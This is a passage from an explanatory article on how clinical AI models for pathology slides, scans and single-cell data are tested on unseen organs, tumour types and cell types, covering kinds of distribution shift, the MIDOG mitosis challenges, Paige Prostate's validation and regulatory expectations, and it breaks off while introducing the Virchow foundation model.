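# Testing clinical AI on unseen organs and cell types: what the tests show and what they miss

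## What changes when a medical AI model meets a new organ or a new kind of cell?

Medical AI models use patterns in images or measurements of the body to predict, for example, whether a piece of tissue contains cancer, where a tumour ends or what type a cell belongs to. Developers train these models on examples from particular organs, patients and laboratories. A shift test checks how well a model works outside them. Investigators keep one group of cases out of training, such as every kidney slide or every cell of one type, and then score the model on that group. Developers often cite a good score as evidence that a model is reliable, both for imaging models meant for the clinic and for models of single cells, most of which are research tools and not cleared medical devices.

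The usual test is less demanding. Developers randomly split one collection of cases with known answers into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, check its progress on a smaller validation set, and use the test set only at the end. In *Exploring Histological Similarities Across Cancers From a Deep Learning Perspective*, Menon, Singh and colleagues (2022) used shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent to train eleven models, each of which learned to tell cancer from normal tissue for a different cancer subtype. The test set for the breast model consisted of breast slides.

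A random split more or less guarantees that the test cases resemble the training cases. If a collection comes from three hospitals, all three will normally appear in both the training and test sets, with the same scanners and the same mix of patients. The score then measures how well the model handles more cases from the same sources. Applying that score to the clinic assumes that future patients come from the same distribution, meaning the same pattern of inputs, frequencies and correct answers. Kilim, Olar and colleagues (2022), in *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift*, call this assumption oversimplified, because tissue, doctors' labelling and machine settings all vary. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that performance on a development test set often does not represent performance after deployment. Cases from a different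 distribution than the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the rest are called in-distribution.

### Slides, scans and single cells

To make a tissue slide, a laboratory cuts a thin section of tissue and stains it, typically with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), two dyes that turn cell nuclei purple and most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the slide at several magnifications. In *Domain adaptation strategies for cancer-independent detection of lymph node metastases*, Bándi, Balkenhol and colleagues (2022) assembled a collection in which an image measured roughly 100,000 by 200,000 pixels and typically took up 3.5 gigabytes. Because these files are so large, software divides each image into small square tiles and processes them one at a time. Menon and colleagues used tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and gave every tile the label of its whole slide, although a slide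 with cancer usually also contains healthy tissue.

Computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) both produce cross-sectional images of the body, CT with X-rays and MRI with a strong magnet and radio waves. Some AI models classify these scans as healthy or diseased. Others outline structures such as a prostate tumour and the organs next to it, so that a radiotherapy team can aim at the tumour and spare the organs.

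In single-cell RNA sequencing, a laboratory separates a tissue into individual cells and measures the activity of thousands of genes in each one. This produces a large table rather than an image, with a row for every cell, a column for every gene, and zeros in most entries. *Multi‐omics–driven precision medicine*, a review of the field, describes such data as sparse and noisy, with substantial batch effects, which are differences between datasets caused by equipment or laboratory procedure rather than biology. Researchers use models of these tables to name cell types or to predict how a cell will respond to a perturbation, which is a deliberate change such as a drug or the silencing of one gene.

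Many recent models of slides, scans and cells are foundation models, which are large models that developers pretrain on broad unlabelled data and then adapt to many tasks. Pretraining needs no expert labels because the training targets come from the data themselves. For example, an image model may have to reconstruct a hidden part of a picture. Geneformer, a single-cell model, receives a cell's genes ranked by activity, adjusted for how abundant each gene is across the whole collection, and predicts the genes that have been masked. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* reports that it chooses from 20,271 genes. Public collections available for such training have grown to tens or hundreds of millions of cells, according to *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models*.

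A pretrained model turns each tile, scan or cell into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises it. Researchers can check what information an embedding holds with a linear probe. As *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, explains, they freeze the large model and train only a simple classifier on its embeddings. Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples, zero-shot use needs none from the new task or group. A user may type "find tumours in this MRI" into a model that handles both images and text, or compare cell embeddings directly without further training. "Zero-shot" means only that the model is given no examples for the task. The organ may well have been in the pretraining data.

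### The usual scores

For yes-or-no questions, most studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For tasks where the model draws an outline, most report the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of their two areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match.

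A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among patients to whom it assigns an 80 per cent chance of cancer, about 80 per cent have cancer. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated.

### Four kinds of shift

Call the input X and the correct answer Y. For a tumour detector, X is an image and Y is "tumour" or "no tumour". The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of image and answer occurs, and one can take it apart in two ways:

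P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, a survey of the problem of shifts in tissue slides, define a shift as any difference in P(X,Y), the joint probability of images and answers, between the training data and the data the model has to work on. They sort shifts by the component that changes. P(X) is how often each image occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the image. P(Y) is how common the disease is, and P(X|Y) describes what diseased and healthy cases look like.

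With **changed inputs**, the images differ but the right answer for any given image stays the same. Researchers call this covariate shift, and Jahanifar and colleagues illustrate it with the same tissue slides scanned on two different scanners, which give visibly different colours. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies different imaging equipment as a change in P(X|Y), because the same disease looks different, and reserves covariate shift for cases such as a model trained on younger patients that encounters older ones. Both kinds of change count as changed inputs here.

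In theory, a difference in patients alone does no harm, because the rule that links image to answer still holds. Castro and colleagues add that the training data must cover the range of variation in the new data. Performance is not guaranteed on kinds of variation that were missing from training. When investigators deliberately leave an organ out, the training data may well fail to meet that condition.

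**Changed disease frequency.** The disease's frequency, P(Y), differs between datasets, but the disease looks the same. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* includes an extreme case. In three test sets, 36 of 78, 27 of 103 and 447 of 449 masses were malignant. An AUROC on the third set would compare the malignant masses with only two benign ones.

A change in how common a disease is can make a model's probabilities wrong without changing how it ranks patients. Suppose half the patients in the training data had the disease, and the model gives a new patient a probability of 80 per cent. Those are odds of 4 to 1, and since the starting odds were even, the scan multiplied the odds by four. In a screening clinic where 5 per cent of people have the disease, the starting odds are 1 to 19, so the same scan raises them to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 per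 cent. The ranking stays the same, so the expected AUROC does not change, but a doctor who takes the 80 per cent at face value will greatly overestimate the patient's risk. A clinic that knows its own disease frequency can correct for this.

**Concept shift** is a change in what a label means. The same image or record now has a different correct answer, so P(Y|X) has changed. Butler and colleagues cite the revised criteria for sepsis, which moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so some patients changed category even though their condition had not changed. In pathology, the shift can arise when two annotators disagree about whether a cell is dividing. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats this as the hardest of the standard shifts. Developers can often partly compensate for changes in P(X), P(Y) or P(X|Y), because some other part of the relationship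 is unchanged. When P(Y|X) changes, the relationship the model learned is out of date. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy except reconciling the labels or relabelling cases by hand.

**A class never seen in training.** Before 2020, no chest-imaging model could have had "COVID-19" among its answers. Doctors had the same difficulty at first. Butler and colleagues recount that the disease had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. Similarly, a cell-type classifier must mislabel any cell type absent from its training data unless it can abstain. The usual correction for changed class frequencies does not help, because it weights each class by its new frequency divided by its frequency in training, which is zero for an unseen class.

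Papers use different names for this last case. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it semantic shift, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) depicts it as a form of label shift, a term other authors reserve for changed frequencies. Readers who see "label shift" in a paper should check which meaning is intended.

### From breast to colon

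In practice, a change of setting seldom fits just one of these categories. Butler and colleagues describe joint shifts, in which several components change together, as "more common than not" in healthcare. A change of organ is a typical example, and Bándi and colleagues documented one well. They trained a network to find metastases (cancer that has spread from elsewhere) in the lymph nodes of breast-cancer patients, then ran it on lymph nodes from colon-cancer patients.

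| | Breast slides used in training | Colon slides used in the test | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in the lymph node | From the breast | From the colon | Changed inputs |
| Origin of the slides | Five medical centres | One hospital, in Arnhem | Changed inputs |
| Slides with a metastasis | 124 of 291 (43%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | Disease frequency: no real change |
| Labelling rule | Clinical practice separates three sizes of metastasis | Metastasis or none, whatever the size | Changed meaning of a label |
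| Other material on the slide | Lymph node and fat only | Necrosis (dead tissue), mucus or other tissue can appear | Never seen in training |

The frequencies match because the researchers chose the slides. They would not match in a pathology department that ran the detector on every slide it received. For a detector with two possible answers, the mucus in the last row is an unfamiliar kind of "no metastasis" rather than a separate class. It would be a fully missing class for a model that names tissue types.

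The breast-trained network still did rather well. Its AUROC was 0.969 on breast slides and 0.937 on colon slides, where a colon-trained network reached 0.954. With only 44 colon slides in the test, the gap between the two networks' colon scores is too small to mean much. The drop was larger in the other direction, with the colon-trained network scoring only 0.865 on breast slides. That network had 75 training slides, compared with 291 for the breast-trained one, so the size and quality of the training data may explain the difference just as well as anything about the two cancers. The change of organ was also small, because breast and colon cancers usually both arise from gland-forming tissue and the healthy background was lymph node in both cases.

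### Biological and technical shift

Two rows of the table are both called "changed inputs", but they have quite different causes. The cancer came from another organ, which is a biological shift, like a new cell type, donor or disease. The slides also came from another hospital, which is mainly a technical shift, like a new scanner, stain or sequencing method.

Castro and colleagues distinguish biological from technical shifts by using Z for the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and treating the image X as an imperfect measurement of it. A biological shift changes Z, while a technical shift changes only P(X|Z), the way the equipment records the anatomy. In their example, a team develops a prostate-cancer model on images from a powerful 3-tesla research scanner, mostly of younger patients, and a clinic then uses it with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines and patients of other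 ages. Both kinds of shift occur here. Worse, the model may have learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

The right remedy depends on why the model fails. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Analysts see that the input data look different and reweight the training cases to match, which is a standard correction for a different mix of patients. It barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitors that give different readings for the same patient. The analysts should have calibrated the measurements, but a change in patients and a change in monitors can look the same in the data.

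A good model should respond to biology and ignore equipment, but pathology foundation models do this imperfectly. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) evaluated ten of them and found that, in most, the embeddings grouped images more clearly by medical centre than by biological class. Centres differ in several ways at once, including staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory protocol (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026), and each centre also has its own patients.

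In single-cell work, what counts as a batch effect depends partly on the researcher's goal. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* defines batch effects as unwanted technical variation, but notes that researchers can also treat differences between tissues, species or individuals as batch effects. Someone building a common map of immune cells from many organs may want to remove the differences between organs, whereas testing a model on an unseen organ is meant to show how it handles those differences.

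### Being right and raising a flag

A shift test also differs from OOD detection, although both concern unfamiliar cases. Investigators run a shift test before a model goes into use, scoring it on cases whose answers they already know. In OOD detection, the system flags inputs unlike its training data during use, when nobody has supplied the answer, so that a person can take over. Jahanifar and colleagues draw a similar distinction in pathology between performing well on familiar classes in new domains and correctly rejecting classes the model was not trained on.

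A model may read slides from a new organ well but fail to warn when it is wrong, or the reverse. If the breast-trained detector reads a colon slide correctly, giving no warning is fine, and a warning takes some of a pathologist's time. It may also get the slide wrong and give a warning, but the dangerous case is a wrong answer without one. An AUROC on colon slides measures ranking errors but doesn't show which of them would have come with a warning.

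## Why are tests on unseen organs and cells offered as evidence of reliability?

A hospital pathology laboratory receives tissue from every part of the body. Developers can collect thousands of slides of the common cancers, but not of a tumour that even a large hospital sees twice a year. Cancers also spread, and a separate training set for every pairing of cancer and site is impractical when breast cancer alone spreads to bone, liver, lung and brain. A laboratory that uses AI on its ordinary workload will eventually give the model samples of a type it was not trained on, so it makes sense to test beforehand how the model handles them.

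Single-cell researchers have a similar problem. A thousand drugs and a hundred cell lines make 100,000 pairs, even at a single dose, and few laboratories could test them all. A model that predicted how an untested cell line responds would save much of that work.

Biology is another reason to expect a good model to work on a new organ. Pathologists recognise cancer in many organs by much the same signs: large, dark, irregular nuclei, many dividing cells, and cells growing into tissue where they do not belong. A model that learned these signs from breast and lung slides should find them in kidney slides too. But if pathologists at one hospital tend to mark cancer slides with a pen, a model might learn to look for ink instead. It would do very well on a random split, because the test slides would also have ink. It would do badly on kidney slides from a laboratory that does not mark them. The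 strongest argument for holding out an organ is that the change removes at least some of these incidental cues, so a model that has learned the disease is more likely to keep working than one that has not.

### The claim for Atlas 2

Aignostics, a Berlin company that grew out of the Charité hospital, is one example of a developer that makes claims of generality. In October 2024 it quoted its chief executive, Viktor Matyas, as saying that its first foundation model let the company quickly develop "algorithms that generalize to the real-world" (Aignostics, 2024). In January 2026 it announced research results for a newer model, Atlas 2, and claimed "best-in-class robustness, a critical requirement for clinical deployment" and the highest average performance across 80 public benchmarks (Aignostics, 2026). The company will use Atlas 2 across its products and license it to others, with regulatory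 documentation for those who want to build it into a medical device. According to *Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026), the model was trained on 5.5 million slides from the Charité, LMU Munich and the Mayo Clinic.

Aignostics made no claim about unseen organs in that announcement. By robustness, it seems to have meant mainly robustness to a change of hospital. According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, the evidence for this includes PathoROB, a benchmark that checks whether a model has learned biology or has learned which hospital a slide came from. Julius Hense, a researcher behind PathoROB, warned that a strong result on a standard benchmark is not enough to trust a model in the clinic. The training set contains 5.5 million slides from three large institutions, so there are probably few organs left to hold out.

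Still, a good score on a held-out organ encourages the same inference, from "robust on benchmarks" to "ready for the clinic". A hospital manager who reads "robust" may well assume it covers new organs, new scanners and new patients.

### Five premises

Suppose a developer trains a cancer detector on slides from ten organs, leaves out the kidney, and then reports an AUROC of 0.94 on kidney slides. To get from that number to "this detector is reliable in the clinic", one has to accept five premises:

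1. The held-out group was unseen. The model had not met kidney tissue in any form before the test.
2. Any change in the score is due to the named shift, here the change of organ.
3. Performance under this shift carries over to the other shifts that the model will meet.
4. When a case is too unfamiliar for the model, the system or its user will notice.
5. The score measures something that matters for patients.

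Each of these can be false even if the 0.94 is correct. A foundation model may have been pretrained on thousands of unlabelled kidney slides even though the developer withheld every kidney label. Kidney cancer can also appear under another organ's label, since a slide labelled "lung" may show a metastasis from the kidney.

If the kidney slides came from a different hospital, a drop in the score might reflect differences in staining rather than the change of organ. An unchanged score can also hide a real loss in performance, because kidney tumours may be easier to spot than the average tumour in the training set. A better comparison is with a model trained on the held-out organ itself, like the colon-trained network that Bándi and colleagues used.

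The kidney score does not directly measure how the model will perform if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating children next year. Anyone who cites the score as evidence of general reliability therefore assumes that a model that performs well under one kind of change will perform well under others. Their argument also depends on somebody catching the worst errors, since even a good detector will get some kidney slides wrong. An AUROC also does not measure the decision that determines a patient's treatment, which is made at one particular threshold, usually after a pathologist has looked.

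How many of the five premises must hold depends on the use. A research laboratory choosing which drugs to try next on a new cell line can often do without a warning system, because the experiment will expose a wrong prediction. The score has to pick out useful experiments, and no patients are involved yet. Most single-cell models are in this position. A hospital that gives its pathologists a detector needs all five premises to hold.

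### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

One clear failure on the kidney would refute the claim that a detector works on any organ. A pass is only a single case that agrees with the claim, and it supports the claim only to the extent that the premises hold.

A failure also needs interpretation. If the kidney slides had an unfamiliar stain, the developer can fairly attribute the low score to the stain rather than the organ. But the developer can no longer claim that the detector handles whatever slides arrive, and a clinic wants to know whether it does. Unless the developer set a passing score in advance, an AUROC of 0.87 can be presented as either a success or a failure.

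Some invented numbers show how much the premises matter. Say a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has learned to recognise cancer in general. If it has, it will pass the kidney test 90 per cent of the time. If it relies on incidental cues, it will still pass 50 per cent of the time, because some of those cues are present in kidney slides too. After a pass, the reader's probability should be

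(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

A failure should lower the reader's confidence from 50 per cent to 17, a drop of 33 percentage points, whereas a pass should raise it by 14 points. But suppose kidney slides were in the pretraining data after all, so that even the model that relies on incidental cues passes 80 per cent of the time. A pass would then raise the reader's confidence only from 50 per cent to 53, and the test would hardly be worth running.

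Holding out more organs strengthens the evidence, but only slowly. A model that works on 74 per cent of organs has a 5 per cent chance of passing on ten picked at random. Ten passes out of ten are therefore still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with failure on about a quarter of all organs. Developers also seldom pick organs at random. They use the ones for which labelled slides exist, and these are mostly the common cancers, although the argument for such tests began with rare ones.

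### What regulators ask for

Regulators start from the other end. They ask which patients and specimens a device is for, and then want evidence from cases like those.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its binding rule for software that helps pathologists read scanned slides is *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The manufacturer must name the specimen type in the device's intended use, the regulator's term for the patients, specimens and purpose that a device is for. The training cases must represent the conditions likely to arise when the device is "used as intended", including several sites and different ways of preparing tissue. The manufacturer must then measure accuracy on an independent dataset, check how far results vary between scanners, operators and sites,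 and run a study in which the intended users read slides with and without the software.

The FDA also publishes guidance, which advises manufacturers but does not bind them. It released its main document on AI-enabled device software as a draft on 7 January 2025. *FDA releases draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists performance validation, risk management plans and clear labelling among the draft's recommendations.

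That text was still a draft in 2026, when Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, told a conference that the agency was going through the comments and planned to issue a final version (MedTech Dive, 2026). The FDA has placed the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority part of its guidance agenda. On 2 October 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA is at an earlier stage with generative AI. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked, among other things, how to evaluate such devices before they reach the market.

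Tarver also said that developers must train AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended-use population, and should validate them in that population. A model tested on an unseen organ does not meet the first requirement, because its training data exclude that organ. By Tarver's account, a developer who wanted to add the kidney to a device's label based on a zero-shot score would therefore have skipped a requirement, however high the score.

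The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, gives similar guidance. Its *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) sets out ten principles. Datasets for training, testing and monitoring should represent the intended patient population, the place of use and the measurement inputs. Training and test sets should be independent, and developers should consider every possible source of dependence, including patients, sites and the way the data were acquired. The amount of external validation should be "proportionate to risk". The principles also call for tests of the clinician and the AI working together, and for monitoring after release. IMDRF is now building on them in a more detailed draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026).

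Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not prescribe a particular test.

The US rule, IMDRF's ten principles and Article 15 do not call for a test on a held-out organ. The closest they come is calling for independent data and several sites, which a developer can provide by holding out hospitals.

### One device and its label

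Paige Prostate is an example of software with a narrow intended use. When the FDA authorised it in September 2021, it was the first AI software designed to point pathologists to the area of a prostate biopsy image most likely to contain cancer. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, describes the intended use as covering scanned slides of prostate needle biopsies that were preserved in formalin, set in paraffin wax and stained with H&E, and specifies the scanner and viewing software. The pathologist first reads the slide without the software's results. If the software then classifies the slide as suspicious, it marks a single point for a second look, and the pathologist makes the diagnosis.

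The manufacturer trained the software on 33,543 slide images from one US site, and then tested it alone on 728 slides from patients who had played no part in its development. Sensitivity, the share of cancer slides it caught (with the mark in the right place), was 94.5 per cent. Specificity, the share of benign slides it correctly passed over, was 94.0 per cent. More than half of the slides came from 217 other sites around the world:

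| | Original site | 217 other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94.1% (128 of 136) | 94.9% (166 of 175) |
| Specificity | 96.7% (177 of 183) | 91.9% (215 of 234) |

This was in effect a shift test within one organ. Most of the hospitals were new, and the scanner was a different make from the one used for the training images. The software found cancer equally well on slides from other hospitals, but its false-alarm rate rose from about 3 per cent to 8 per cent. The FDA's summary attributes the false alarms to blur, pen marks and other artefacts, and suggests that differences in patients and slide preparation may explain the gap between sites. However, all the study slides went through one scanner, and other hospitals had sent in the outside cases for an expert opinion, so those cases may not be typical of the hospitals' work.

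A second study tested the software in use. Sixteen pathologists read 527 slides, first alone and then with the software's result. Their average sensitivity rose from 89.5 to 96.8 per cent, with no significant change in specificity. "Defer for more information" counted as a positive answer, and most of the gain came from cancer slides that pathologists moved from "no cancer" to "defer". In practice, deferring would mean getting another stain or a second opinion, which is still much better than missing a cancer. The two specialists gained 2.9 points and the fourteen generalists gained 8.0. The FDA noted that the study did not evaluate the effect on a patient's final diagnosis, which usually draws on several biopsies.

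All of this evidence concerns the prostate. If someone ran Paige Prostate on breast biopsies and got an AUROC of 0.95, it would be an interesting result about the model, but it would concern a use outside the label and add little to the case for using the device on prostates, where direct evidence already exists. Other products are similarly narrow. *AI in the Pathology Lab*, a review by the consultancy Innolitics, covers four that the FDA allowed onto the market between 2021 and 2025, three for prostate cancer and one for cervical screening.

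### When another organ still matters

A model intended only for prostate biopsies can still be given unfamiliar tissue. When a urologist takes a prostate biopsy through the rectum, the needle can pick up a little bowel tissue. Occasionally, a tumour in the prostate has spread from the bladder or is a lymphoma. These samples would all arrive as prostate needle biopsies, within the model's intended use, although it may have seen few or none like them in training. Tests on other tissues give some idea of how it would handle them.

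The evidence matters more when one foundation model serves many products. Aignostics plans to put Atlas 2 into its whole range and into other companies' devices. Each device will need validation on its own specimens, but all will use the same embeddings, so a weakness in the embeddings could affect every product at once. A prostate study would not reveal that the model confuses two kinds of tissue found only in the liver, but tests across many organs might, even before anyone built a liver product. IMDRF points to a related risk with generative AI, where a manufacturer may build on a foundation model whose origins it does not control. Such a manufacturer may not know which organs the model was trained on, and testing may be the only way to find its weaknesses.

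Such tests can also help a developer decide what to build next. If a frozen model already does fairly well on an organ it has not seen, a small set of labelled slides may be enough to adapt it. For a rare tumour, only a small set will ever be available and the final validation will also be small, so evidence from neighbouring tissues deserves some weight.

The US rule for pathology software also requires manufacturers to describe on the label the situations in which a device may fail, including any limitations in the data used to develop it. A failed test on an unfamiliar tissue belongs on the label if that tissue could plausibly turn up in the specimen.

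## How well do imaging models work on organs they were not trained on?

A tissue-slide model trained on several kinds of tumour usually keeps most of its accuracy on a new kind if the feature it detects looks much the same in all of them. Losses vary, and the largest tend to occur when something else changes along with the organ, such as the laboratory or the part of the slide. On scans, a model also needs someone to indicate what to outline before it can outline an unfamiliar organ, and that hint can provide much of the answer.

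### Dividing cells in ten kinds of tumour

Pathologists count dividing cells because tumours with many of them tend to be more aggressive, and many grading schemes use the count. On an H&E slide, a dividing cell shows up as a mitotic figure, a dark clump of chromosomes. Mitotic figures look broadly similar in breast and bladder tumours, although the surrounding tissue differs, as do the dying cells and other dark objects that a model can mistake for them. This similarity makes counting mitotic figures a fairly favourable task for testing a model on unseen tumours.

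The cleanest design is leave-one-tumour-type-out. With labelled slides of seven tumour types, investigators train a model on six, test it on the seventh, and repeat until each type has been held out once. They also train a model on all seven and test it on new cases. If that model scores 0.80 on melanoma and the model trained without melanoma scores 0.74, leaving melanoma out of training lowered the score by 0.06.

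MIDOG (mitosis domain generalization), a series of public competitions, uses a simpler test in which the organisers fix one set of tumours for training and another for testing. *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 edition. Nine teams received 405 training cases from six types of human and dog tumour, with labels for all but one type. The test had ten cases from each of ten tumour types, which now included cat tumours. Teams submitted their software and never saw the test images. The training set had also included two of the ten test types, labelled dog mast cell tumours and unlabelled human melanomas, although from other scanners.

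The organisers ranked teams by F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of mitotic figures the software found, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of mitotic figures it missed. This is the Dice score calculated from counts of cells instead of areas.

The organisers also ran their own networks. One was trained only on human breast cancer. Another had the same basic design but was trained on all six types in the training set, with more variation in stain colour.

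| Test tumour | Laboratory | Breast-only network | Six-tumour network | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human melanoma | Utrecht | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Human astrocytoma (brain) | Erlangen | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Human bladder carcinoma | Erlangen | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Dog breast carcinoma | Vienna | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Dog mast cell tumour (skin) | Berlin | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Human meningioma (lining of the brain) | Erlangen | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
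| Human colon carcinoma | Utrecht | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Dog haemangiosarcoma (spleen) | Vienna | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Cat soft tissue sarcoma | Vienna | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Cat lymphoma (gut) | Vienna | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| All ten together | | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The network trained only on breast tumours did about as well on human bladder tumours as the network trained on six tumour types, but it scored only 0.23 on breast tumours from dogs. Judging by organ alone, one would have expected the opposite. Its five lowest scores included all four tumour types from Vienna, whereas it had little difficulty with the dog tumours from Berlin. The scanner alone cannot explain this, since the bladder slides were scanned on the same model as the Vienna slides. Slides carry traces of the laboratory that made them, and the six-tumour network had trained on two other dog tumour types from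 Vienna, so much of its improvement may come from familiarity with that laboratory's slides rather than with more kinds of tumour.

The winning entry, from the University of Warwick, scored between 0.65 and 0.83. Its score on bladder carcinoma, a tumour type it was not trained on, was close to its score on the dog mast cell tumours in its training data. This is decent evidence that a mitosis detector can work on a new tumour type. Its weakest result was on astrocytoma, where the tumour, the laboratory and the scanner were all new. That score is based on only ten cases, so its 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.38 to 0.79.

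Aubreville and colleagues also estimated the effect of other unfamiliar conditions across all the teams, and found that scores dropped by about 0.06 for cat tissue and 0.05 for tumours with spindle-shaped cells. The cat sarcoma belongs to both groups and had the lowest score of all when scores were averaged over single images, as they were for these estimates. This one difficult tumour may therefore account for much of both drops.

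No entry had trained on astrocytoma, so these results don't show how much of the low score comes from unfamiliarity. Astrocytoma may be hard even for models trained on it. Testing this would require training a model on labelled astrocytomas and comparing its score. After the challenge, the organisers released MIDOG++, a larger labelled collection with 11,939 mitotic figures from seven tumour types. It makes the full leave-one-out rotation possible for those seven, but it does not include astrocytoma.

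Pathologists also disagree about which cells are dividing, which limits how high any score can go. The organisers later restained the test slides with an antibody that marks dividing cells and relabelled them with its help. Two of the pathologists who had labelled the original slides, working from H&E alone, scored 0.736 and 0.700 against the new labels, so 1 is the wrong benchmark for the algorithms. The winner's 0.764 does not mean that it beat the pathologists, because the algorithms also found a smaller share of the cells under the new labels.

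### The same tumour, another part of the slide

In the 2022 challenge, every test image was a hotspot, a region that a pathologist had picked because it seemed to contain the most dividing cells. Software that reads a whole slide also has to process the tissue outside hotspots. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2025 challenge, which added two other kinds of region from each slide. One was random tissue, and the other was a region that a pathologist chose because it was full of things that resemble mitotic figures, such as dying cells, inflammation, ink and out-of-focus patches.

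The organisers reused the ten tumour types from 2022 and added human glioblastoma (a brain tumour) and human lung adenocarcinoma, both from a new laboratory with a new scanner. The best of the 14 ranked teams scored an F1 of 0.740 over all regions. The winning score in 2022 was higher, but the test was easier, so the drop does not mean that detectors have got worse.

By tumour type, the median score across teams ranged from 0.444 on glioblastoma to 0.808 on dog haemangiosarcoma. Part of this spread comes from differences in how many mitotic figures the images contained, so it doesn't only reflect how well the detectors worked on each tumour type. The glioblastoma images contained 36 mitotic figures and the cat lymphoma images 657. Suppose a detector finds 70 per cent of the mitotic figures in both and raises 30 false alarms in each. On the lymphoma it gets 460 right and misses 197, for an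 F1 of 0.80. On the glioblastoma it gets 25 right and misses 11, and its F1 falls to 0.55 because 30 false alarms lower the score more when there are fewer mitotic figures to find.

Performance varies by region even within a single slide, where the patient, stain and scanner are the same. Averaged over the teams, F1 was 0.735 in hotspots, 0.638 in random tissue and 0.479 in the difficult regions. The detectors found about two thirds of the mitotic figures in all three types of region, but false alarms rose from about one in five of the marked cells in hotspots to three in five in the difficult regions. Some of this rise occurred because the difficult regions contained the fewest real mitotic figures, which makes a larger share of the marks false, but a pathologist checking those marks would still find most of them wrong.

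A test on held-out tumours that used only hotspots would not have shown this. Hotspot scores would not have identified the more robust detectors either, since their correlation with difficult-region scores was weak (0.36) and not statistically significant, though 14 teams are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Aubreville and colleagues conclude that current algorithms should not be run on whole slides without validation on wider areas.

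The 2025 test also wasn't purely a test on unseen tumours. Ten of the 14 teams trained on public collections of dog mast cell tumours and dog breast cancer, both among the test's twelve tumour types. The rules allowed this, and it was probably sensible if the aim was to build the best detector, but it means the overall score mixes results on familiar tumours with results on new ones.

An earlier study of breast cancer found that a change in the operation can also affect how well a model works. In *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, Jarkman and colleagues (2022) took a metastasis detector trained on sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes to which a tumour drains, and tested it on nodes from axillary dissections. Surgeons remove one or a few sentinel nodes to see whether the cancer has spread. In an axillary dissection they remove many more nodes from the armpit, usually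 in patients whose cancer is more advanced. The cancer and tissue type are the same in both.

The score was the average share of metastases the detector found at several fixed false-alarm rates. It was 0.838 on the public test slides, 0.744 on sentinel nodes from a local hospital, and 0.503 on axillary nodes, although the axillary sample was small and the uncertainty very large. Adding local slides to the training data recovered much of the loss. A list of shifts by organ would not have included the change from sentinel to axillary nodes. By contrast, the breast-trained network of Bándi and colleagues did change organ, and its performance fell rather little on colon metastases.

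### Rare cancers and pathology pretraining

Virchow, a pathology foundation model, is the best-known example of a model that seemed to work on almost any cancer. In *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*, Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) pretrained it on about 1.5 million slides from a large New York cancer hospital, then trained a single cancer detector on its embeddings. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.95 across nine common and seven rare cancers, and about 0.94 on the rare ones alone.

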